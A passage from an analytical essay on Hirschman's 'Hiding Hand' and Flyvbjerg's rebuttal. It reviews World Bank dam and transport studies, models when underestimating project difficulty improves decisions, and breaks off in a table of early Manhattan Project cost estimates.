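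Flyvbjerg's reply came before Kreiner's article, but it contains a good reason for keeping the narrow notion. People who may change the plan as they go can also change it to hide a failure. The organisers of the 2012 London Olympics reported a small saving instead of a large cost overrun by adopting a higher budget and comparing the final cost with that. The promoters of the Øresund bridge between Denmark and Sweden hid an overrun in the same way. Flyvbjerg avoids this by measuring every project against the estimate in force when somebody decided to build it.

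Comparing results with the original forecast is the right rule for costs. It works badly for benefits when a project's purpose has changed, because the project can fall short of its forecast while producing something its planners never thought of measuring. An evaluator of San Lorenzo could compare its costs with the original budget and still count the family farms as a benefit.

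## What have other samples of projects found?

Two later studies sorted projects financed by the World Bank into benevolent and malevolent cases, and both found more benevolent ones. Neither study used Flyvbjerg's definitions of the two cases.

### What the supervisors remembered

Ika judged each of 161 projects on its management and on what it delivered. Projects that failed on management but delivered something worthwhile counted as benevolent, and those that failed on both counted as malevolent. About 21 projects (13 percent) were benevolent and about five (3.1 percent) were malevolent. The other 84 percent did not fail on management, so they counted as neither.

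The judgements came from a survey. According to Flyvbjerg, Ika asked World Bank project supervisors to recall a completed or nearly completed project they knew and to rate its performance on a seven-point scale. Ratings of 1 to 3 counted as failure and 4 to 7 as success.

Flyvbjerg criticized these data in his 2018 reply and again in *On De-bunking "Fake News" in the Post-Truth Era* (2019), where he, Ansar and colleagues dismissed the results as "garbage-in-garbage-out". They argued that people remember outcomes as better than they were and that survey respondents tend to hide failures. They also pointed out that the scale has four options for success and only three for failure, so random answers would make projects look successful on average.

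The uneven scale matters less than they suggest. If supervisors had picked one number at random for each judgement, about 24 percent of projects would have been classed as benevolent and 18 percent as malevolent, a ratio of four to three, whereas Ika found about four to one. Still, a supervisor with no strong opinion may well choose the middle of the scale, and Ika counted a 4 as success. Flyvbjerg also wrote that the method "seems manipulated", knowingly or not, but neither reply contains any evidence that Ika manipulated it on purpose.

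The choice of projects is a bigger problem. Supervisors picked which project to describe, and people may prefer to talk about one that went well. Some of the projects weren't finished, so nobody could yet know how useful they would be. The Bank's ratings also suggest that the supervisors remembered too few failures. *Public Policy Failure* (2023) examined more than 400 Bank projects that ended between 2016 and 2018 and found that about 25 percent failed even by a fairly narrow standard, whether they had followed normal procedures and delivered what they promised. In Ika's sample, only about 16 percent failed on management. The two standards aren't identical, but the gap between the failure rates is in the direction Flyvbjerg would expect.

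Flyvbjerg also argued that Ika's result, if correct, would overturn the psychology of the planning fallacy, but a project can run late and over budget, as the planning fallacy predicts, and still be useful. Ika would call that benevolent. Ika's survey is weak evidence about how often this happens, but a better survey could get the same result without contradicting the psychologists.

### Forty-three dams

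Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins kept Ika's scheme but used monetary figures instead of the supervisors' opinions. They started with the hydropower projects that the World Bank financed between 1975 and 2015 and excluded multipurpose dams, whose benefits are hard to calculate. Of the remaining 57 projects, 43 had the figures they needed.

A dam counted as a management failure if it cost over 10 percent more than estimated, and as an overall success if its net present value was positive. Fourteen dams were benevolent cases, meaning they overran by that much but still succeeded overall, and nine were malevolent cases, which overran and failed overall. The other 20 stayed roughly within budget, and all but two of them were worth building. The benevolent dams gained $11.3 billion and the malevolent ones lost $2.3 billion, at 2016 prices.

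The authors concluded that planners of promising dams can reasonably go ahead before quantifying every risk, especially where electricity is scarce. But they cautioned that the World Bank appraises projects more carefully than most lenders, and that the malevolent hand might well dominate among badly appraised dams.

They also compared average ratios, as Flyvbjerg had, and reported a cost ratio of about 1.5 and a benefit ratio of 1.8 to 1.9. But the cost average covers only the 23 dams that went over budget by more than 10 percent, and the benefit average covers only the 19 whose benefits beat the forecast by more than 10 percent. Ten dams are in both groups. Leaving out every dam with disappointing benefits guarantees a high benefit ratio, so the comparison can't show which error was larger.

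Across all 43 dams, the average cost ratio is 1.27. The authors don't list benefit ratios for the 24 dams that did not clearly beat their forecasts. If those ratios averaged more than about 0.84, the overall benefit ratio would still be higher than the cost ratio. That is quite possible, but the published test doesn't establish it.

The abstract also claims that 75 percent of the dams were "even more successful than anticipated", but that figure is the share of dams whose benefits exceeded their costs. It would include a dam that planners expected to produce $500 million in net benefits but that produced only $50 million.

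### Where the $11.3 billion came from

Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins attribute the $11.3 billion to "the ingenuity of the project managers", but that figure is the entire net present value of the 14 dams, including whatever value the planners had expected from the start.

For nine of the 14, the paper gives both planned and actual benefits. Planners expected these nine to gain about $2.6 billion, and they gained $6.8 billion. The other five gained the remaining $4.5 billion, but their benefits were at most 10 percent above forecast, which for at least four of them wasn't enough to make up for the cost overrun. The Itumbiara dam in Brazil, for example, cost 51 percent more than estimated and turned out worse than planned, but it still gained $2.4 billion without needing to be rescued.

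The unexpected gains may not be due to ingenuity either. The authors valued each dam's electricity at the cost of building and running a fossil-fuel plant that would produce the same amount over 40 years, so the dam's benefits go up if fuel becomes more expensive than the planners expected.

Suppose a dam replaces an oil-fired plant that would cost $5 million a year to own and maintain, plus $10 million a year for oil. The dam's benefit is then $15 million a year. If the price of oil doubles, the benefit rises to $25 million, a benefit ratio of 1.67, even though the dam produces as much electricity as planned. The ratio is higher because the planners underestimated the price of oil, which is unrelated to their creativity.

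The gain is still real, since the country avoids buying expensive oil. But the paper doesn't separate higher fuel prices from higher output, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the managers. Many of the "actual" benefits are also still forecasts, because the paper counts benefits over 40 years and a dam that opened in 2015 won't reach that age until 2055. On the other hand, the paper leaves out benefits such as irrigation, flood control and lower carbon emissions, so some dams may have been worth more than its figures suggest.

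### Which dams would the true cost have stopped?

The paper doesn't check whether an honest cost estimate would have stopped any of the benevolent dams. Readers can check this roughly by using its figures to compare what each of these dams actually cost with the benefits its planners expected.

Ten of the 14 projects would have looked worthwhile even at their true cost. The exceptions were Yantan in China, Sigalda in Iceland, Sir in Turkey and La Higuera in Chile, though Sir and La Higuera fell short by little more than 1 percent. These four dams together gained about $1.8 billion, of which Yantan gained $1.2 billion.

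Honest estimates might also have prevented some of the losses. The Guavio dam in Colombia cost nearly two and a half times its estimate and lost $1.7 billion, almost three-quarters of the total lost on the nine malevolent dams. The paper doesn't give the dam's planned benefits, but planners who knew the true cost would have rejected it unless they expected benefits of at least 2.45 times the estimated cost. Avoiding it would have saved about as much as the four good dams gained. If the true costs had stopped all nine malevolent dams, the saving would have been $2.3 billion.

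The comparison most relevant to Hirschman is closer to $1.8 billion against up to $2.3 billion than to $11.3 billion against $2.3 billion. The sample is small and a single dam dominates each side, so this doesn't show that ignorance was harmful overall. But the headline figures greatly exaggerate how much good it did.

### Why dams look bad in one dataset and good in another

In Flyvbjerg's data, 82 percent of dams were malevolent. In the World Bank sample, only 21 percent were.

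Much of the difference comes from how the researchers classified projects. Flyvbjerg compared the ratio of actual to forecast benefits with the ratio of actual to forecast costs, while Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins asked whether each dam was worth its cost. The Rampur dam in India cost 15 percent more than estimated, and its benefits were no more than 10 percent above forecast, so it is malevolent by Flyvbjerg's rule. It is benevolent by Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins's rule because it had a net gain of $355 million.

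Under Flyvbjerg's rule, seven of the 23 dams that ran well over budget are benevolent and 16 are malevolent, which reverses the result. Nine of the other 20 dams would count as benevolent because their benefits clearly beat the forecast, although they had no large overrun to make up for. The paper doesn't give enough information to classify the remaining 11. The malevolent share of the whole sample would therefore be between 37 and 63 percent, much higher than 21 percent but lower than Flyvbjerg's 82 percent.

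The rest of the difference probably comes from the dams themselves and from how the researchers measured benefits. The World Bank dams had much smaller overruns, and the sample excludes multipurpose dams. Flyvbjerg compared first-year electricity output with the forecast, so a rise in oil prices would not affect his benefit ratio. The study of World Bank dams counted avoided fuel costs over 40 years, which a rise in oil prices could greatly increase. A dam that produced 10 percent less electricity than forecast would therefore have a shortfall in Flyvbjerg's data but could still count as a great success in the other study.

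### Did the projects earn the return their planners expected?

Two much larger studies avoid some of these problems by using a project's economic rate of return, the discount rate at which its benefits equal its costs. A higher rate means a better project. The rate combines the effects of overruns, delays and disappointing use in one figure.

Ika and Feeny (2022), in *Optimism Bias and World Bank Project Performance*, compared the returns that the Bank estimated at approval and at closing for more than 2,800 projects appraised between 1960 and 2019. The estimates at approval were too optimistic for about 60 percent of the projects, and optimism reduced the chance of a satisfactory rating by 17 to 20 percent.

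Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins cite this study as partial support for the benevolent hiding hand, but they seem to have misread it. They treat 17 to 20 percent as the share of projects that turned out unsatisfactory, compare it with the 60 percent that were optimistic, and conclude that at least 40 percent of the optimistic projects ended up satisfactory. But Ika and Feeny's figure is the difference between optimistic and realistic projects' chances of a satisfactory rating. For example, if 80 percent of realistic projects are rated satisfactory and optimism lowers that by 20 percentage points, then 60 percent of optimistic projects are rated satisfactory and 40 percent are not. The result depends on the rate for realistic projects, so it can't be calculated from the 17 to 20 percent alone.

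Many optimistic projects were probably still satisfactory, but that isn't evidence that they were rescued. Ika and Feeny's result is, if anything, mildly unfavourable to Hirschman, since the optimistic projects did worse than the others. Part of the difference may come from how the Bank rates outcomes. Its rating considers whether a project earned its expected return, so a project with an inflated forecast is likely to lose marks for missing it.

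Parra López (2026), in *Optimism Bias in Multilateral Development Banks' Infrastructure Appraisals*, found more encouraging results in 574 transport projects. The World Bank, the Asian Development Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank had financed the projects and reported their results between 2000 and 2024. The World Bank's road projects were expected to return 35.6 percent on average and actually returned 37.6 percent. Its rail, port and airport projects returned 29.0 percent on average, against an expected 29.9 percent. Neither difference was statistically significant. Returns fell below the discount rate in fewer than 2 percent of the World Bank's road projects and about 8 percent of its rail, port and airport projects.

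Costs were about 11 percent higher than planned on average, and projects typically finished nearly two years late or more. The returns still matched the forecasts because traffic was also higher than forecast, by 5 percent for road projects and 2 percent for the others. Parra López says that the errors cancelled out. Sawyer described a very similar pattern for the American canals, but here it appears in the averages of a large sample that nobody chose for its successes.

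As with the canals, the extra traffic may not have come from anything the builders did. China accounts for 86 of the projects, and growth there may have brought more traffic than similar roads would have had elsewhere. The banks also calculated the returns only about a year after completion, so the estimates still depended on forecasts of later traffic.

Parra López's explanation is that the borrowing country promotes the project while the bank appraises it, and the bank knows it will have to report on the result. National governments often do both jobs. In one French review, 10 of 13 transport projects returned less than expected, and five had negative returns. Parra López takes the contrast as a sign that inflated forecasts come more from strategic misrepresentation than from honest optimism. That is plausible, but development banks also finance few projects as complicated as high-speed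 railways, which probably explains some of the difference.

A slightly higher cost estimate might have stopped the projects that only just qualified for a loan. World Bank road sections with an expected return no more than two percentage points above the discount rate ended up with returns about 60 percent higher than forecast, on average. Those expected to beat the discount rate by more than 24 points did slightly worse than forecast. This pattern could arise without any creative problem-solving, because when forecasts are wrong in both directions, the lowest tend to be too low and the highest too high. But it suggests that correcting cost estimates upwards without changing the benefit estimates would have led the Bank to reject some good roads.

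In *Project delivery performance*, Chapman (2024) also argues, using data on major road schemes in England, that the usual view of infrastructure is too negative. Roads also did better than most other projects in Flyvbjerg's data, so good results for roads are weak evidence about railways or dams.

### The samples compared

| Study | Projects | What counts as success | Time horizon | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
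| Flyvbjerg | 2,062 infrastructure projects, 327 with both cost and benefit figures | Benefit ratio higher than cost ratio | First year of use | About 20% benevolent, 80% malevolent |
| Ika | 161 World Bank projects | Supervisor's rating of at least 4 out of 7 | Completion or near it, from memory | 13% benevolent, 3% malevolent |
| Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins | 43 World Bank dams | Positive net present value | 40 years, partly forecast | 33% benevolent, 21% malevolent |
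| Ika and Feeny | Over 2,800 World Bank projects | Satisfactory rating | Evaluation after closing | 60% too optimistic, and these did worse |
| Parra López | 574 transport projects | Return compared with forecast and discount rate | About a year after completion, then forecast | Average returns near forecast, few negative |

The percentages in the first three rows aren't directly comparable. Flyvbjerg sorted every project into one of two groups, while Ika left most projects out of both groups and the dam study left out nearly half. Among projects that had gone wrong on management or cost, about 81 percent of Ika's and 61 percent of the dams still succeeded. Those figures are much higher than the 13 and 33 percent in the table, and they better show how often a troubled project turns out to be worthwhile. Flyvbjerg's data can't provide an equivalent figure.

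### Has anyone observed the creativity?

None of these samples records what people did when their projects got into trouble. Ika complained that Flyvbjerg treated the management of projects as a "black box", but he classified projects by inferring creativity when a badly managed one succeeded. The dam study infers it from a positive net present value after an overrun. A project can meet either condition without creativity, for instance because it had a large margin to begin with.

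*Exploring and Advancing the Fifth Hand Principle of Project Behavior* studied a project at the Danish tax authority, paying close attention to what managing it was like for the people doing it. It found that the project was both a success and a failure, depending on whether one looked at the whole or at its parts. This detail is useful, but a study of one project can't show how common such behaviour is.

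The "Fifth Hand" in the title is an attempt to account for both the planning fallacy and the Hiding Hand. Thiel and Grabher quote its supporters as saying that it can help people understand when to trust their guts and when to rely on statistics or rules of thumb. That would be valuable if planners could use it to tell in advance which kind of project they had. But if the idea is only that both patterns occur, almost any result would fit it.

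The dispute has also produced a reference work, the *Cambridge Handbook of Project Behavior* (Ika and Pinto, 2025), which collects chapters on why projects depart from their plans and what to do about it. Two of Flyvbjerg's 2018 critics cover the two sides of the argument, Ika in a chapter on the planning fallacy and Room in one on the Hiding Hand. Flyvbjerg isn't among the contributors. Another chapter looks for simple rules that could block a disastrous project when somebody first proposes it.

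Researchers could look for creativity in the projects they have already counted. Yantan would be a good place to start, since it is the largest of the four dams that an accurate cost estimate would have stopped, and its benefits were 3.75 times the forecast. They would need to find out what made it so expensive, what the engineers did about it, and how much of the extra benefit came from the engineers' changes rather than from the price of fuel.

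## When would underestimating the difficulty improve the decision?

Underestimating a difficulty can help only by changing someone's decision. An example with invented numbers shows when that change is for the better.

A ministry is considering a project with a benefit of 100 and a basic cost of 80, in millions of dollars after discounting. The project will also run into a difficulty that costs 50, less whatever people save by finding ways round it. If the project is good, they save 40 and it ends up worth 10. If it is bad, they save only 10 and it loses 20. The planner has the low opinion of human inventiveness that Hirschman described and expects savings of 10 either way.

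| | Benefit | Basic cost | Difficulty | Savings | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good project, in fact | 100 | 80 | 50 | 40 | +10 |
| Bad project, in fact | 100 | 80 | 50 | 10 | −20 |
| Either project, to a planner who sees the whole difficulty | 100 | 80 | 50 | 10 | −20 |
| Either project, to a planner who sees 20 of the difficulty | 100 | 80 | 20 | 10 | +10 |

A planner who sees the whole difficulty rejects the project, which is a mistake if the project is good. A planner who sees only 20 of it calculates a gain of 10 and goes ahead. For the good project that figure is correct, because the 30 of overlooked difficulty cancels the 30 of overlooked savings. But the bad project looks the same in advance, so the planner again calculates a gain of 10, starts it, and loses 20.

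The planner's figure equals the project's true value, plus the overlooked difficulty, minus the overlooked savings. So overlooking a difficulty improves the decision only if the project is worth doing and the planner also overlooks savings greater than its true value. The overlooked difficulty must also exceed the gap between the overlooked savings and the true value, which is 20 here. If the planner overlooked less of the savings, seeing the whole difficulty might not stop the project. For example, a planner who saw the whole difficulty but expected savings of 35 would calculate +5 and go ahead.

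Hirschman wanted planners to underestimate a project's difficulty by roughly as much as they underestimate their own creativity. Planners who managed this would always make the right choice. But they would have to underestimate the difficulty by 30 in a good project and not at all in a bad one, and they can't tell which is which.

### How often the gamble has to succeed

Suppose a share *p* of such projects is good. Starting all of them earns an average of 10*p* − 20(1 − *p*) per project, which is positive only if *p* is more than two-thirds.

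The same reasoning works for any gains and losses. Starting every project produces a net gain if the ratio of the average gain to the average loss exceeds (1 − *p*)/*p*, the number of failures for each success. If half the projects succeed, the average gain only has to exceed the average loss. If a fifth succeed, it has to be more than four times the average loss, and if a tenth succeed, more than nine times.

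This rule applies only to projects that an accurate forecast of the difficulty would have stopped, so Flyvbjerg's finding that about a fifth of projects were benevolent can't simply be used in it.

For the World Bank dams, the result depends on whether we count every benevolent dam or only those that the true cost would have stopped. Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins counted 14 benevolent dams, which gained about $800 million each, and nine malevolent ones, which lost about $260 million each, so total gains far exceed total losses. But the true cost would have stopped only four of the 14, and those gained about $450 million each, less than the roughly $580 million each needed to offset the nine failures. Without the largest dam on each side, total gains and total losses are about equal, at roughly $600 million.

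Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins also mention the Chukha dam in Bhutan, where unexpected geological problems drove the cost 159 percent above the estimate. Its benefits still exceeded its costs, and they think planners who had suspected the problems would most likely have rejected it. They are right only if the planned benefit-cost ratio was below 2.59. Even then, one dam can't show that planners should skip geological studies, because judging that rule also requires counting the dams that hit bad rock and never paid for themselves.

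Underestimating difficulty has the best chance of helping when there is no natural limit on how successful a project can be. A computer program can attract a hundred times as many users as its makers expected, and one such success can make up for many failures. A dam's output is limited by its turbines, though the electricity may turn out to be worth more than anyone forecast.

The rule also assumes that the ministry would gain nothing by spending the money elsewhere. If it could gain 5 that way, a good project would be only 5 better than the alternative and a bad one 25 worse, so more than five-sixths of the projects would have to be good.

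None of this requires a planner to be ignorant. A planner who sees the whole difficulty, and knows that three-quarters of such projects save 40 and the rest save 10, will expect savings of 32.5 and a net gain of 2.5, and will go ahead. If only half the projects save 40, the same planner will expect a net loss of 5 and refuse. Both decisions are the best available without knowing which projects will save 40. Underestimating the difficulty is therefore at best a substitute for knowing how inventive people usually are, and it works only when they are inventive often enough.

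### Trying it out first

The ministry may also be able to find out which kind of project it has. Suppose a pilot costs 3 and reveals the type, and the ministry continues only with good projects. If half are good, the average result is 5 before the cost of the pilot and 2 after it. That is better than refusing every project, which would earn nothing, or committing to every project, which would lose 5 on average.

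| Share of good projects | Start every project | Refuse every project | Run a pilot first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −14 | 0 | −1 |
| 50% | −5 | 0 | +2 |
| 75% | +2.5 | 0 | +4.5 |
| 90% | +7 | 0 | +6 |

The pilot is the best choice when between 30 and 85 percent of the projects are good. Below that range, the ministry would spend too much testing bad projects, and above it, so few projects are bad that testing every project isn't worth the money.

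But neither planner in the example would pay for the pilot. The one who sees 20 of the difficulty is sure the project is worth 10 and would think the pilot a waste of 3, while the one who sees the whole difficulty is sure the project will lose 20. Only a planner who is unsure how much people will save has a reason to find out. So underestimating a difficulty can do harm even when it leads to a good project, because it removes the reason to look for a cheaper way to decide.

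A pilot is also useful only if it runs into the difficulty, and some difficulties appear only at full scale or after many years. A bus line with ten buses may work well on a street that would jam with two hundred. At Karnaphuli, a small trial mill in 1953 would have had good bamboo, so its managers would not have learned what happens when the bamboo flowers.

A few such misses are enough to make a pilot worthless. Suppose half the projects are good, and half of the bad ones pass the pilot because their difficulties don't appear in it. The ministry then loses 3 on average, which is worse than refusing every project. The pilot has to screen out more than 80 percent of the bad projects to do better than that refusal.

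A pilot team may also give up on a good project because it is free to leave, if Hirschman was right that people search hardest for a solution once they can no longer back out. In the example, a pilot that catches every bad project must also recognise more than 60 percent of the good ones to be worth its cost.

Many of Hirschman's admirers like experiments anyway. Woolcock (2019), in *Why Does Hirschmanian Development Remain Mired on the Margins*, traces a line of writers since the 1950s who thought standard planning methods unsuited to complicated reforms. One of them, Rondinelli, argued in 1983 that development projects should be "policy experiments". But Woolcock also accepts that some problems are too complex for any amount of experience or preparation to have revealed them, and wants organisations that can deal with such problems. A pilot might help a funder judge that ability. A team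 that copes well with surprises in a small trial may cope with different ones later, though probably not if they are much bigger.

Pilots also take time. Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins care about delay because they think lenders are so cautious that poor countries wait too long for electricity. They cite an estimate that lack of access to the grid costs Africa about 2 percent of its output each year. However, a delay usually postpones a project's costs as well as its benefits. In the example, at a discount rate of 5 percent, a year's delay reduces the value of a good project from 10 to about 9.5, and the pilot still earns 1.8 on average. For a project worth 200, the same delay would cost nearly 10. A ministry with good reason to expect a gain that large should probably start at once.

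### Two errors with the same cause

Hirschman's planners make two mistakes that offset each other. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) trace a different pair of mistakes to the habit of treating each decision as unique, which makes people forget both the other chances they will have and how similar plans turned out.

People become too cautious when they judge a risky project without considering the others they could take on. Suppose a company can take on a project with an even chance of gaining 30 or losing 20, which is worth 5 on average. A manager who considers it alone sees a 50 percent chance of a loss and may well refuse. But if the company takes on ten such projects with independent results, the chance of losing money overall is only 17 percent. With a hundred, it is less than 2 percent, so if managers refuse them all, the company gives up a nearly certain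 profit.

Forecasts tend to be too optimistic when people forget how similar projects went. *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes an example from the same article. In 1976 Kahneman was working with a team in Israel to write a school curriculum on judgment and decision making. After about a year, he asked everyone to write down how many more months they would need, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30. He then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. About 40 percent had given up, and the rest had taken at least seven years. The expert already knew this when he wrote down his own estimate, which was also between 18 and 30 months. The team finished eight years later.

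These errors can cancel out. The company's project is worth taking if its chance of success is above 40 percent. A manager who insists on 70 percent but overestimates every chance by 30 percentage points will take exactly the right projects. If the overestimate is 45 points, the manager will also accept a project with a true chance of 25 percent, which loses 7.5 on average.

The forecast's optimism therefore has to match the manager's excess caution in size. It also has to be about equal for every project, or the manager will favour the projects with the most exaggerated forecasts over the best ones. The argument that the manager is too cautious also requires the company to have many projects that won't all fail together. Ten power stations that depend on the same fuel price are closer to one large gamble than to ten small ones, and a small country putting most of its budget into a single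 dam may be right to be cautious.

The company could instead look at its projects as a group. Seeing how often they succeed would correct its optimistic forecasts, and seeing how little risk they carry together would correct its excessive caution. It would then make better decisions than a manager whose optimism and caution happen to offset each other.

### When confidence improves the work

A forecast can also affect how well people do the work. *Confidence-Enhanced Performance* (Compte and Postlewaite, 2004) analyses a lawyer who is offered one case after another and argues better when confident. The lawyer's confidence depends on how many cases the lawyer remembers winning. After a defeat, the lawyer sometimes blames unusual circumstances, such as a hostile jury, and doesn't count the case.

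Forgetting defeats helps the lawyer win more often in cases worth taking anyway. It also leads the lawyer to take some cases that are worth taking only because of the extra confidence, and some that are not worth taking at all. Compte and Postlewaite prove that a small amount of forgetting always helps on balance in the long run, because the bad cases it adds are few and only slightly bad, while the lawyer performs better in every case.

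In a version with invented numbers, a win pays 100, and the work the lawyer gives up to take a case is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100. The lawyer accepts a case if the expected payment is higher than the value of that work.

| Defeats forgotten | Believed chance of winning | True chance of winning | Average gain per case offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 12.5 |
| 28% | 60% | 52% | 13.2 |
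| 85% | 90% | 58% | 11.7 |

A lawyer who forgets roughly a quarter of their defeats does slightly better than one who remembers them all. Forgetting most of them is worse, even though the lawyer wins more often, because they accept too many cases that aren't worth the time.

The argument depends on confidence improving performance. Compte and Postlewaite cite experiments in which it seems to. In one, white men who were good at maths did worse on a test after hearing of a stereotype that Asian students are better at it. These experiments measure how individuals perform on short tasks. Confidence may help an engineer lead a team better for years, but it doesn't change how hard the rock in a tunnel is. The benefit also comes from repeating an activity many times, so the argument doesn't show whether a city should be optimistic about its only concert hall.

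Hirschman's planners aren't much like this lawyer, who gains from having a high opinion of their own abilities. The planners have a low opinion of theirs and need to underrate the task. Compte and Postlewaite also mention a simpler case that is closer to Hirschman's. In it, confidence has no effect on performance, but a decision maker demands too much before acting, for instance an expected benefit of 125 for every 100 of cost. Overestimating benefits by up to 25 percent then improves decisions, but overestimating them any further lets in bad projects.

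This holds only if the demand is really too strict. A ministry may insist on 125 because it can't afford every project worth more than 100. If an optimistic forecast gets a weaker project approved, the ministry may have to turn down a better one.

In *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation*, Bénabou and Tirole (2002) explain how not knowing one's chances could help someone with weak willpower. Suppose a student rates the effort of studying for an exam at 40 and the value of a good result at 100. The chance of success if the student studies is equally likely to be 35, 50 or 80 percent. In September, the student wants to do the work if that chance is above 40 percent. By spring, the effort is immediate but the reward is still distant, so the effort feels a third greater, and the student will do the work only if the chance seems better than about 53 percent.

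A student who doesn't know the true chance goes by the average, 55 percent, and does the work, for an average gain of 15 as judged from September. A student who knows the true chance does the work only if it is 80 percent, and gains about 13 on average. So in September the student is better off not finding out. Finding out would be better for a student with no willpower problem, who would do the work at 80 or 50 percent but not at 35, and would gain nearly 17 on average.

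Bénabou and Tirole show that, in their model, information never hurts someone who doesn't have the willpower problem or someone who would otherwise do nothing. If the average chance had been 45 percent, the student wouldn't have done the work in spring anyway, so information could only help. Hirschman's timid planners are in a similar position once they have seen the difficulty. They are about to refuse, and learning how often people solve such problems might change their minds.

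Underestimating the difficulty is more likely to help when a government sincerely wants a reform but expects to lose its nerve when the unpopular part arrives. Even then, confidence can backfire. Bénabou and Tirole point out that confident people are tempted to coast when ability can replace effort, as when a student only needs to pass. Similarly, builders who expect an easy tunnel might do too few test borings.

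The two papers differ on how far people can fool themselves. Compte and Postlewaite's lawyer stays too hopeful because nothing forces the lawyer to face the true record. Bénabou and Tirole assume that people know they tend to forget bad news and allow for it, so they can't always fool themselves in the same direction. On that assumption, forgetting bad news tends to help when the work is very hard and willpower is weak. When the work is only moderately hard and willpower is fairly good, people do better to be honest with themselves, though they may still get stuck in denial.

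### Can anyone use the error on purpose?

A planner who has read Hirschman would find it hard to underestimate the next project's difficulties deliberately. The planner in the example can't believe the difficulty is 20 while knowing it is 50. Compte and Postlewaite compare trying to do this with setting one's watch ahead to be on time for meetings, which may work once or twice before the owner starts correcting for it. They think people can fool themselves more easily without trying, especially when the results of their work are vague or when they belong to a team and can blame each other. A project's final cost is definite, but people can still blame an overrun on special circumstances.

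The planner could choose not to investigate, which requires no false belief. If more than two-thirds of the projects are good and a site survey would frighten a timid ministry away, skipping the survey gives a better result on average. But to know this, the planner must know that more than two-thirds are good, and could tell the ministry so.

The remaining option is to tell somebody else that the difficulty is 20. This is strategic misrepresentation. If the project is bad, the ministry that believed the promoter bears the loss, and the promoter may lose nothing. Suppose the promoter earns a fee of 5 for any project that starts. A bad project then costs the ministry 20 and still earns the promoter 5, so the promoter has no reason to lie only about good projects. The public would have to trust the promoter, without any check, to decide which projects justify deception.

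A promoter who honestly believes that people will save 40 has a better option, which is to share the risk. In the example, a good project costs 90 and a bad one 120. If the promoter offered to pay half of any cost above 90, they would pay nothing for a good project and 15 for a bad one. For a fee of 5, only a promoter who was fairly confident of having a good project would make that offer. Public agencies can't easily do this because their money is also the public's. But they could announce in advance that independent auditors, perhaps several, will examine a project during and after construction. Conversable Economist's *Infrastructure Projects History of Understated Costs and Overstated Benefits* (2021) relays this proposal.

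Deception also stops working once funders expect it. Suppose the ministry learns that promoters usually report a difficulty of 20 when it is really 50. It will treat every report of 20 as 50, calculate a value of −20 and refuse. This stops the bad projects, but it also stops a project whose difficulty really is 20 and which would be worth 10 even with savings of only 10, because its promoter can't prove the report is true. Bénabou and Tirole find the same problem within a single person. Someone who habitually forgets bad news can't fully trust good news.

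### Correcting the costs but not the benefits

Accurate cost forecasts can also lead to worse decisions if planners correct nothing else. In the example, the planner who sees the whole difficulty still expects savings of only 10 and therefore refuses every project. If more than two-thirds of the projects are good, the ministry was better off with the uncorrected forecast.

Jenkins, Olasehinde-Williams and Baurzhan (2022), in *Is there a net economic loss from employing reference class forecasting*, argue that underestimating the difficulty could improve decisions about dams. They studied 57 hydropower projects that the World Bank financed and asked what would have happened if the Bank had used reference class forecasting. The Bank would have avoided some dams that lost money, but it would also have rejected good dams, giving up more in benefits than it avoided in losses. Errors in forecasting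 a dam's net present value were closely related to errors in forecasting its benefits and only weakly related to errors in forecasting its costs.

*The Economic Performance of Hydropower Dams Supported by the World Bank Group* (Baurzhan, Jenkins and Olasehinde-Williams, 2021) reports that 70 percent of 57 dams went over budget, yet as a group they produced large net benefits. A forecaster who looked only at their costs would have thought them a poor investment.

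The choice of reference class also matters. Ansar, Flyvbjerg and colleagues (2014), in *Should We Build More Large Dams*, calculate that planners need to raise cost estimates for large dams by 99 percent to remove the bias. That correction would lower a planned benefit-cost ratio of 1.8 to 0.90, and the World Bank would reject the dam. But the 43 World Bank dams with full figures cost only 27 percent more than estimated on average. With that correction the ratio would be 1.42, and the dam would still look like a good investment.

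One could reasonably object to judging these decisions by how the dams turned out. If some dams beat their forecasts only because fuel became more expensive, a planner who rejected them may have decided sensibly and been unlucky. A past rise in oil prices isn't a good reason to approve weak dams in future unless lenders have some reason to expect another.

British transport planners have used reference class forecasting since 2004, according to the British government's *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals*. Park (2021) found in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* that the average cost overrun in Britain fell from 38 to 5 percent after the method was introduced. This is good evidence that budgets became more realistic, but not that Britain chose better projects. Adding 31 percent to every budget would have reduced a 38 percent overrun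 to 5 percent, even if officials had built nothing more cheaply and rejected no bad projects.

Whether correcting only the cost estimate does harm depends on whether people's creativity saves money or brings in income. In the example, it saves money, and the final costs of 90 for a good project and 120 for a bad one include those savings. If half the projects are good, the average cost is 105, and a planner who uses that figure will rightly refuse. If three-quarters are good, the average is 97.5, and the planner will rightly go ahead. But in the ferry example, the manager discovered a new source of income, freight, which a record of costs would leave out even though it included the dredging.

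A ministry that raises its cost estimates should therefore also check how the benefits of the same projects turned out, and correct its benefit forecasts. The correction won't always favour building. It would cut the passenger forecasts for the railways in Flyvbjerg's data by about a third, so even more of those railways would fail. It would raise the traffic forecasts for the World Bank roads in Parra López's sample by about 5 percent.

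## Did the Manhattan Project and Apollo begin by underestimating their difficulties?

Hirschman wrote about dams, farms and factories. People who want a government to take on a huge project more often cite the atomic bomb and the Moon landing, as some proposals for AI now do. The Manhattan Project and Apollo were *crash programs*, meaning concentrated, urgent and heavily funded efforts to reach a technical goal by a near date. Both succeeded, in the sense that they reached their goals. "Success" means only that here, because nobody can calculate a benefit-cost ratio for an atomic bomb. Both also cost several times as much as some early estimates, so they look like good examples of the Hiding Hand.

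### How $50 million became $2.2 billion

The Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs, never had a single original estimate. It had at least five.

| Date | Who gave the figure | Amount | What it covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1941 | A committee under the physicist Arthur Compton | $50–100 million | Separating enough uranium |
| December 1941 | Vannevar Bush, head of wartime research | $4–5 million | Physics, engineering plans and pilot plants |
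| May 1942 | James Conant, Bush's colleague | $500 million | Five production methods at full scale |
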